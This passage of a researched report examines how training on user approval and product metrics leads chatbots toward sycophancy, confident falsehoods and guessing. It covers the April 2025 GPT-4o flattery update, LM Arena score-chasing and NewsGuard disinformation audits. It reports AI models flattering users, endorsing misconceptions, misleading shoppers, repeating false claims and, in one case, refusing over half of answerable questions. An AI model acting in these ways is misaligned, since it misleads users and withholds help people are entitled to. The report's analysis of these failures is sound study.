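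The shopping test is an extreme case because the researchers designed it so that honesty would often disappoint. They also tested the trained model on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, where four types of misleading language, including vague wording and unsupported claims, each became about 8 to 10 points more common. These smaller increases are in the same direction as the shopping result but less certain, because another AI model did the labelling and human judges who labelled such texts agreed with one another very little.

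In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models for commercial and political success instead of user satisfaction. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who compared two texts, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou trained each model on the winning texts and, in one version of the method, on the audience's comments as well. They also instructed the models to stay truthful.

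The best-known result is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That sounds enormous, but it is a rise from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or about three more posts in a hundred, and it applies only to Qwen. These are the shares of texts with a factual fault, as judged by GPT-4o, for the version of the method that used comments:

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
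|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product in a sales pitch | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in a campaign statement | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in a social media post | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Five of the six rates went up, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate and slightly more popular. Training for engagement therefore does not always reduce accuracy. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often after training, yet the simulated buyers hardly preferred them to the old ones. If false claims won customers, sales should have risen too, so some of the increase in misrepresentation may be a side effect of the training process.

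The errors were often small. In one Qwen-style exaggeration, a post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80, while the news story had reported at least 78. People who shared such a post would have no reason to suspect it.

Simulated customers are a weak substitute for real ones, but El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims were the reason.

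### How sycophancy leads to factual errors

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can occur without an error about a checkable fact, as when a chatbot calls a bad poem wonderful. Factual errors can also occur without sycophancy, as when an AI Overview gives the wrong opening year for a museum.

Sycophancy and factual error overlap when the user states a false belief. If someone writes that they think London is the capital of France, a model that agrees is both sycophantic and wrong. OpenAI's rules for its models prohibit this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the rule that the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question.

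An AI system's agreement with users and its confident falsehoods can have the same cause, because raters may reward both. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic researchers collected 266 common misconceptions. Models that predict human preferences often scored a well-written answer endorsing the user's misconception above an accurate answer correcting it.

Flattery may even raise the error rate on questions where the user expresses no opinion. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

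The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9). The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user's message included a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user mentioned being sad. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, most of which is well above these averages.

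To test whether any extra training on a few thousand responses would have made the models worse, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Shorter answers didn't explain the difference either. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

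The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored 8.6 points lower on general knowledge. A company that relied on those tests could therefore release a warmer model without noticing that it had become less accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues did not use user ratings, so their experiment tests only whether making a model warmer leads to more errors. The result matters for training on user approval if users reward warmth, which seems likely but which they did not test. They also note that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs, and that messages combining a factual question with sadness and a false belief may be rare. A company might well be able to train a model that is warm and accurate, but it would have to reward both.

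### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a company relying too much on user approval is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI confirms the main events in its own account. Some details below come from employees who spoke to the New York Times, many anonymously.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new signal was a reasonable idea, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

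Adding a new training signal can weaken an existing one even if the existing signal's weight stays the same. Suppose the main signal has a weight of 70 and all the others together have 30. If engineers add a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a weight of 40, the main signal's share of the total falls from 70% to 50%. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that memory can make sycophancy worse. One of its model designers also blamed the update's initial system prompt. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

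The version that OpenAI chose, known internally as HH, did well in the offline tests and stood out in the A/B test, where users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its expert testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

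OpenAI launched HH anyway because users in the test had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about the flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore an earlier version.

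Users liked HH in the test but complained about it within days, possibly because compliments become annoying when repeated. The people who complained in public may also have had different tastes from the average user. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the first explanation. In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which people get tired of, but it would help less with a false answer that the user still believes a year later.

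The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, which was one of the last couple of updates that Altman said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI also promised to let problems such as hallucination block future launches. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes, so outsiders could not check them. Neither of OpenAI's statements gave a factual error rate for HH. The case is strong evidence that user approval can override expert doubts, but it doesn't show how many more false answers the update produced.

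### User preferences and the LM Arena leaderboard

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user preferences well before the April update, according to the Wall Street Journal (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, relies heavily on unnamed people who worked on the model. They said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used the choices to train GPT-4o. OpenAI called the method LUPO internally, for "local user preference optimization".

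GPT-4o was very good for growth. One person who worked on the model described the rise in daily users as a "'wow' bump", much larger than a small but statistically significant increase. Employees could track GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards, and managers praised it at company meetings and on Slack.

Early versions of the model that relied heavily on user signals apparently improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. But an anonymous version that OpenAI put on LM Arena was very popular with users. Similarly, in an experiment by Wen and colleagues, approval rose and accuracy barely changed. The comparison is loose, because a science test doesn't measure everyday factual accuracy and no outsider has seen OpenAI's results.

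LM Arena lets anyone ask a question, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with essentially the same formula that a reward model uses, so a company that trains a model on side-by-side choices also trains it to rank well on the leaderboard. One of the Journal's sources said, "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

A high rank on LM Arena is valuable because customers, investors and journalists follow its leaderboard. In April 2025 Meta took second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation. The different version it released to the public ranked around 32nd when LM Arena tested it. LM Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules.

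LM Arena has also tried to correct its ranking. Since 2024 it has been able to estimate and subtract the part of a model's success that comes from longer answers, headings, lists and bold type. Under this correction GPT-4o mini dropped and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and in 2025 the site made the corrected ranking the default. The correction works only for features that a program can count, such as words and headings, so a confident false answer still beats a cautious true one of the same length and format if voters prefer it.

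According to people who worked on the model, some OpenAI employees warned early on that overusing user signals could make it unsafe. The company kept using these signals in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular. OpenAI says it adjusted its training after the April incident to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and was less agreeable. So many users protested that Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Turley told employees the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. Competition was also increasing, and in November Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena.

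Altman's "code red" memo followed on Monday 1 December (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). In it, he asked for "better use of user signals" as well as the speed and reliability improvements already mentioned. The Journal reports that this was the memo's top priority, and that Altman gave LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be at the top. This is unusually direct evidence of the incentive, because the chief executive named both the training signal and the public score it should improve.

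The Journal's reporting is not evidence that OpenAI repeated its mistake. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of user signals and could now enjoy the benefits. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI carefully balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, which lets it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable. This describes a reasonable way to use feedback, but the April update had also gone through expert review and extensive testing, and the result depended on what the company did when experts and users disagreed.

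### When human feedback makes models more truthful

Training on human feedback has also reduced false answers. In 2022 OpenAI tested its instruction-following model, InstructGPT, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on popular myths. A version trained only on example answers gave truthful and informative responses to about 21% of the questions, and training on human preferences raised this to about 41%. In 2023 OpenAI reported a large improvement on the same test from giving GPT-4 this kind of training.

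The InstructGPT results were less encouraging on tasks where the model had to stick to a given text. The version trained only on examples made things up in about 8% of cases, and the version also trained on human feedback did so in about 17%, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. Perhaps raters recognised common myths easily, whereas to find an invented detail they would have had to compare the answer with the text line by line.

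This training also made GPT-4 worse at estimating its own chances of being right. Beforehand, when the model gave an answer an 80% probability, the answer was correct about 80% of the time. On a test of general knowledge, the average gap between probability and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. A product that should decline to answer when it is unsure needs good estimates.

How well human feedback promotes factual accuracy depends a great deal on what the raters know and can check. A company can hire specialists or give raters more time, but both cost more than counting clicks from people who already use the product. It can also do without raters, but only for questions where a program can verify the result, as in mathematics and code.

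Another option is to ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, a paper from early 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues had raters judge a shopping assistant's advice only after seeing a simulation of what happened when the customer followed it. Assistants trained this way misled customers less and helped them more than those trained on immediate ratings. This works well for shopping, because someone who buys a phone for its 5G will soon discover if it doesn't have any. But a student who gets a wrong date from a chatbot may never find out, in which case asking a month later would produce the same rating.

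## Why products answer when they could decline

A model that lacks the information to answer a question can either guess or decline to answer. Training on user approval can make guessing more likely, and so can the ordinary accuracy tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Some of the metrics companies use to manage finished products encourage guessing even more strongly, because a false answer raises them as much as a true one.

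### When any output counts as a success

The clearest example is the generation-success metric, which counts finished outputs. Suppose a company tries two versions of a question-answering product on the same 1,000 questions:

| | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 850 | 820 |
| False answers | 150 | 60 |
| Declined | 0 | 120 |
| Generation success | 100% | 88% |

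The cautious version gives 90 fewer false answers and only 30 fewer true ones, but a manager who looked at just the last row would think the product had got worse.

Engineers have good reason to track finished outputs, since a sudden drop usually means something has crashed. This becomes a problem when the software records "I don't know" in the same category as a crash. A company can log abstentions separately, but it then has to decide how many to accept.

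The problem can be worse in an automated pipeline, where nobody reads the output before it goes out. For example, a publisher might use one model to turn news articles into short scripts and another to read them aloud, with the audio going straight to an app. If the first model declines an article because it is too garbled to summarise, the app has an empty slot and an engineer gets an alert. If the model invents the missing facts instead, the file arrives on time without an alert, so the engineer has no reason to check it.

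Engineers often program such software to retry a failed step, so a publisher can release guesses without anyone having chosen to. Suppose the model declines a particular article 70% of the time and the software tries up to five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The other 83% of the time, the publisher gets a script that the model would usually have declined to write.

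Companies seldom publish their answer rates, so outsiders can't tell how much these figures matter. There is a hint in Altman's "code red" memo, in which, according to Quartz, he asked for a ChatGPT that could answer a wider range of questions. But that could as easily mean fewer needless refusals as more guesses.

### The answering threshold

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining scores 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected value of answering is

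p − (1 − p)c

Answering pays when this is greater than zero, which happens when

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer harms a user four times as much as a right one helps, because they act on it and have to undo the damage, that user wants an answer only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

The company's threshold can be much lower, because it pays mainly for the errors that people notice. If a noticed error costs it 2.5 and users notice one in ten, the average error costs it 0.25. Its threshold is then 0.25/1.25, or 20%. (Each side measures its losses against its own gain from a right answer, so the two scales need not match in dollars.)

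The company and the user both want an answer when the model's confidence is above 80%, and neither wants one when it is below 20%. Between those levels, the company gains from an answer and the user loses. At 50%, for instance, an answer is worth an average of 0.375 to the company and −1.5 to the user. A team judged only on generation success has no threshold, since every output is worth 1 to it.

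Declining has costs too, and *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) puts separate dollar prices on an error and an abstention. If declining costs *a*, answering pays when

p > (c − a)/(1 + c)

A user who loses 4 from an error and 1 from a refusal should want the model to answer only when it is more than 60% likely to be right. If the company loses 0.25 from a refusal, the same as from an average error, its threshold drops to zero and it should want the model to answer everything. The paper defines the "user" who sets these penalties as the organisation that deploys the model. That makes sense for a bank that runs a model for its own staff, but the person harmed by a public chatbot's error has no say in the penalties.

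An experiment with real models shows the same conflict. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. When the models had to answer every question, they got 86.9% right and 13.1% wrong. Şenol then had them list the facts they needed, rate their confidence in each, and answer only if their average confidence reached 0.9. They got 78.7% right and 8.9% wrong, and declined 12.3%. If a right answer is worth 1, the change raises the value of a hundred questions from 34.5 to 43.1 for a user who loses 4 from an error, but lowers it from 83.6 to 76.5 for a company that loses 0.25.

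Telling a model how its answers will be scored doesn't make it abstain when it should. *I-CALM* (2026) told GPT-5 mini the scoring before asking it factual questions. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, the model should have answered only when it was at least 70% sure, but 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all guessing, but the error rate stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut errors to 28.5% of answers, although the model should then have abstained every time. A company that wants a high confidence threshold therefore has to train the model to use one or build it into the product.

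A single threshold also can't suit every question. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser et al., 2026) surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games.

### What audits of chatbots found

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests how chatbots handle false claims circulating online. It sells data that AI companies can use as guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three prompts that researchers write for each claim. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading one assumes it is true, and a malicious one tries to get around the model's safeguards. With ten claims, each chatbot gets 30 prompts.

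NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) give results for two months in between, when NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
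| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Whether the chatbots got better or worse over the year depends on how heavily a falsehood counts against them. NewsGuard (2025) also reports a broader "fail rate", which counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49% to 35%. If a debunk scores 1, a refusal 0 and a repeated falsehood −*c*, the total for a hundred prompts was 51 − 18*c* in 2024 and 65 − 35*c* in 2025. The later chatbots are better if *c* is below about 0.8, so they are an improvement for the company that loses 0.25 from an error but much worse for the user who loses 4.

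NewsGuard says false answers rose because the chatbots stopped declining prompts and began to search a web that contains a lot of propaganda. In its August 2024 figures, the chatbots answered 69 of every 100 prompts and repeated the falsehood in 18, or 26% of their answers. If they had answered the other 31 with the same error rate, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. This suggests, roughly, that fewer refusals account for about 8 points of the 17-point rise and worse answers for the other 9. The share due to fewer refusals could be larger, because the chatbots had probably declined many prompts that they would have got wrong.

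Fewer refusals can't explain the result for Perplexity, an AI search engine. The Decoder reports that it debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated 46.67% of false claims a year later. It had not refused any in 2024, yet it alone accounts for almost 5 of the 17 points. Adding web search doesn't explain its decline either, because Perplexity had searched the web from the start. The web may have contained more falsehoods in 2025, or the claims tested that August may have been harder.

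The results also depend on which claims are tested, because NewsGuard chooses new ones for each audit. Between July and August 2025, the rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points while refusals fell by only 5, and between June and July both fell. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* summarises another NewsGuard audit from 2024, in which ten chatbots declined 25% of 570 prompts but still repeated the false claim in 32%. Web search and fewer refusals probably both raised the error rate, but the audits are too small and variable to show precisely how much each contributed.

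The two causes are also connected, since web search removed a common reason for declining. In June 2025, posts claimed that flight data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran. The data showed no such flight, but established newspapers had repeated the story. Talbot and Olson report that six of eleven chatbots presented it as fact six days after it first appeared. A model without web access would have had no information about such recent events and could easily have said so, but web search gave the chatbots a story to repeat.

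These rates don't apply to everyday use, because a third of the prompts are written to get around the safeguards and every prompt concerns a falsehood that is already spreading. The disappearance of refusals probably extends beyond these prompts, since a 2025 European Broadcasting Union study that used ordinary news questions also found that AI assistants almost never declined to answer.

NewsGuard's later audits suggest that chatbots have improved somewhat since August 2025. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda, using neutral and leading prompts but no malicious ones. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the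 time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The remaining quarter includes muddled answers that were partly right. NPR had no separate category for refusals, so the test can't show whether the chatbots had become more cautious.

For their audit *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) prompted three voice assistants to produce false claims as realistic, radio-style audio. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Google's Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. Alexa+'s result shows that a mass-market product can decline, although refusing to help a propagandist is different from admitting ignorance.

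### Would users leave a chatbot that says "I don't know"?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made the commercial case against abstention in The Conversation in September 2025, in response to Kalai and colleagues. Xing argued that users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing had seen a similar reaction in an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings, even when the confident readings turned out to be wrong.

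People dislike individual refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people in the United States rate a chatbot's responses to 18 questions. Some responses were true and some false, and for most participants either two or four were refusals. On a five-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and false answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals. Participants had some sense that the false answers were wrong, since they rated them as less accurate than the true ones, but they still preferred them to refusals. A company that trained a model on these ratings would therefore teach it to guess.

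Their overall opinion of the chatbot fits Xing's prediction less well. It did not differ significantly between versions that declined 0%, 11% and 22% of the questions. The exception was people with a strong need for definite answers, who gave the version that never declined a rating 0.41 points higher. These participants were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so refusals may be most needed by the users who most dislike them.

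The experiment only partially tests whether users would leave. Participants were paid to finish a session of about 17 minutes, and even the higher refusal rate was below Xing's 30%. The refusals also replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, and a chatbot that declined mainly when it would have been wrong might have earned better ratings. But participants did not rate the remaining answers as more accurate when the chatbot sometimes declined, so users may give a company little credit for caution.

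Votes on Chatbot Arena show the same tendency as the satisfaction ratings, but the effects are small. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly voters favoured different traits, with zero meaning no preference. Factual correctness scored +0.11 and confident statements +0.10, while refusing and admitting uncertainty each scored −0.05. Participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also preferred full compliance to any style of refusal, but that study tested safety refusals, which people may resent more than an honest "I don't know".

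A company can also have its chatbot answer and say that it is unsure. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Those who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when that confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Admitting doubt therefore did little damage to the chatbot's credibility, but it can't have protected people much from wrong answers either.

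Learning that an answer was false had a far larger effect. Trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points on average when participants learned this, and rose by 0.45 when they learned the answer was true. Abstaining would make commercial sense if everyday users regularly found out that answers were false, but usually nobody tells them.

Overall, the evidence supports Xing's account of how people react to a single refusal but does not establish whether they would stop using the product. An A/B test that varied the refusal rate and tracked retention for several months would provide much better evidence, and any large AI company could run one.

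### The harm of declining too often

A refusal prevents an error only if the model would have been wrong. In Şenol's experiment, the models declined some questions, but when required to answer, they had got about 69% of those same questions right. Declining them was worthwhile only for users whom an error harms more than about twice as much as a right answer helps. Other models have been far more cautious. In a test cited by Nahar and colleagues, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

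A needless refusal can hurt someone. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product needs to know immediately what to do, and a chatbot that declines every medical question would withhold even the well-established advice to call a poison centre. In the formula, *a* is large for such a question, which lowers the threshold for giving advice the model is sure of. A wrong dose could also do serious harm, so the chatbot might reasonably give the emergency advice but decline to name a dose.

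The downside of a refusal also depends on where the user looks next. In NPR's test, the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, so a user turned away by a chatbot could have ended up worse informed by searching instead. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. When a search engine withholds its summary, the user still has those links, so declining has less of a downside for a search engine than for a chatbot.

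Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Microsoft's Bing did so for fewer than half. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had gone wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google replied that such questions are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave people useful context and links.

Often the best response is a partial answer that gives the information the model has and notes what is missing. This counts as a finished output, so it doesn't lower the generation-success metric. But the caveat has to come early enough for people to read it. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI repeated the false story and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. The caveat that it could find no official confirmation didn't appear until the sixth paragraph.

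## Speed, cost and how much checking an answer gets

When an answer is uncertain, an AI product can check it instead of guessing or declining to answer, for instance by searching the web or working through the problem at greater length. Checking makes the user wait and costs the company money. Both effects show up immediately in the company's figures, while most of the errors that checking prevents would not.

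### What checking adds

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. Some of the best public figures on how this affects answers to everyday questions are in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the technical report released with the model in August 2025. OpenAI tested its models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. The fast version of GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 11.6% of its responses, and the reasoning version in 4.8%. Another AI model graded the responses and agreed with human graders on only 75% of claims, but grading errors alone probably don't explain a gap this large. Reasoning may not explain all of it either, because the two versions are separate models.

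Reasoning helps less when the model has to rely on memory, because thinking for longer can't recover a fact, such as a birthday, that the model never learned. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, the fast version got 47% wrong without web access and the reasoning version got 40% wrong.

Web search can supply facts a model lacks. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search, while a version with search answered 90%. The test favors search because each question has one short, undisputed answer that can be found online. On contested news, search can just as easily find a falsehood, as it did in NewsGuard's audits. OpenAI initially charged developers about 3 cents per query for the search version.

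A model can also review its own draft in a second pass, with mixed results. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check and revise its answers to school mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues at Meta had more success that year with a method in which a model drafts a biography, writes questions about the facts in it, answers each one without looking at the draft, and then revises. The share of correct facts rose from 56% to 71%, though the final biographies contained fewer facts. Both experiments used older models, but they suggest that a second pass works better when it is independent of the first. A second pass also requires the model to write at least twice as much.

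Answers cost more and take longer when the model writes out its reasoning first. At launch, GPT-5 cost developers $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), so a 500-token answer cost half a cent. If the model first wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer cost 3.5 cents, and at 100 tokens a second the user waited an extra half minute. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but the answer with reasoning should still cost it about seven times as much as the one without.

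### The ChatGPT router

The obvious way to save money is to check only the answers that need it. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5, a group of models, some fast and cheap and others slow and expensive, with a program called a router that chose between them for each message. Until then, users had picked a model from a menu, which Altman called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

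According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router based its choices on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on measured correctness and on two signals of user approval, namely when users switched models and which responses they preferred.

The router broke for part of the first day of GPT-5's launch, and the model "seemed way dumber" as a result, Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Users could not see which model was answering, and some suspected OpenAI of sending expensive questions to cheap models. Within days the company let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. It had sharply cut paying customers' quota at first, but now raised their limit to 3,000 Thinking messages a week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle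 auto fast and thinking modes for more*.

Some of the trouble may have arisen because routing is hard. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as hard as building Amazon's recommendation system. A router has to estimate a question's difficulty before any model has tried to answer it, and a short question about a drug dose can look easier than it is.

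Even so, the router greatly increased the use of reasoning. Shortly after the launch, Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, from 7% to 24%. These are shares of people, so the share of messages that used reasoning was probably smaller. The higher limits may also explain part of the rise among subscribers.

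On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, which costs about $5 a month. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it was doing this "to maximize choice". These users would now get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest of the new models, unless they selected Thinking from a menu. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

### Why OpenAI removed it

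WIRED, which first reported the change, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily active users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises the report and links the loss to waiting times, since a reasoning model can take minutes to answer a hard question. OpenAI has not confirmed this. It told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back for them when the technology improved.

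The claim about delay is plausible because people react to much shorter waits. In 2009 Jake Brutlag of Google described experiments that delayed search results by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds without changing them. People then made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches. The group with the longest delay still searched slightly less after Google restored the normal speed. These experiments isolate the effect of delay, whereas the router changed the wait, the model and the style of the answer at once. But people may be more patient with a chatbot than with a search engine, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

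Cost is also a likely motive, although the evidence is circumstantial. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a saving that OpenAI expected few people to notice. The arithmetic supports a cost motive. If a free user brings in $1 a month and sends 26 messages a week, each message earns about 0.9 cents, less than the extra 3 cents that reasoning costs. A $20 subscriber who sends as many messages brings in about 18 cents for each. That difference would explain why OpenAI kept the router for subscribers in December, but subscribers may also have been more willing to wait.

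User preference is the hardest explanation to assess because OpenAI has not published the feedback. People who disliked the router may have disliked the wait, the reasoning model's drier tone, or not knowing which model they would get. They could notice all of these directly, but they often couldn't tell whether the slower answer was more accurate. Free users also gained little choice, since they could already select a mode before December. When they had to select reasoning manually, fewer than 1% of them used it on a given day. Many probably didn't know the option was there.

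Nobody outside OpenAI knows how removing the router affected accuracy. Suppose the router had sent 5% of free users' questions to a reasoning model, and that model produced responses with a major error less often than the fast model by the 6.8 percentage points OpenAI measured for GPT-5. Removing the router would then raise the overall share of such responses by about a third of a percentage point. The true effect could be larger, because the router was supposed to pick the questions on which reasoning helps most. But OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 on the same day, and if the new fast model was better than the old one, free users' answers could have become more accurate overall. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-5.2 with and without the router on the same questions. It may have done so, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

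### What replaced the router

OpenAI has mostly replaced the router with manual controls. On 14 September 2026 it also stopped switching Plus and Pro users from Instant to Thinking automatically, except for safety purposes. Those users now choose how long the model thinks with a slider. Free and Go users have a Think button, which OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) along with unlimited text chats. ChatGPT Business still has automatic reasoning, through a setting that OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* calls "Higher intelligence".

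The Think button does less than the router did, because it gives more time to Luna, the small model that free users already have, instead of calling a stronger one. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users to its* criticised this, and OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the free model it replaced. The company's figures support that reply. On financial, medical and legal questions, responses with a factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol, the larger model for subscribers. Luna therefore produced responses with errors about 1.2 times as often as Sol. The difference is fairly modest, but the test compared models and didn't measure how much the Think button helps either of them.

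In January 2026, OpenAI also reduced how long GPT-5.2 thinks on its Standard and Light settings because "we observed users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut to Standard in February. The January change accidentally shortened the Extended setting too, so people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it for more than three weeks. OpenAI said it was looking for the best balance between quality and speed, but gave no figures for either.

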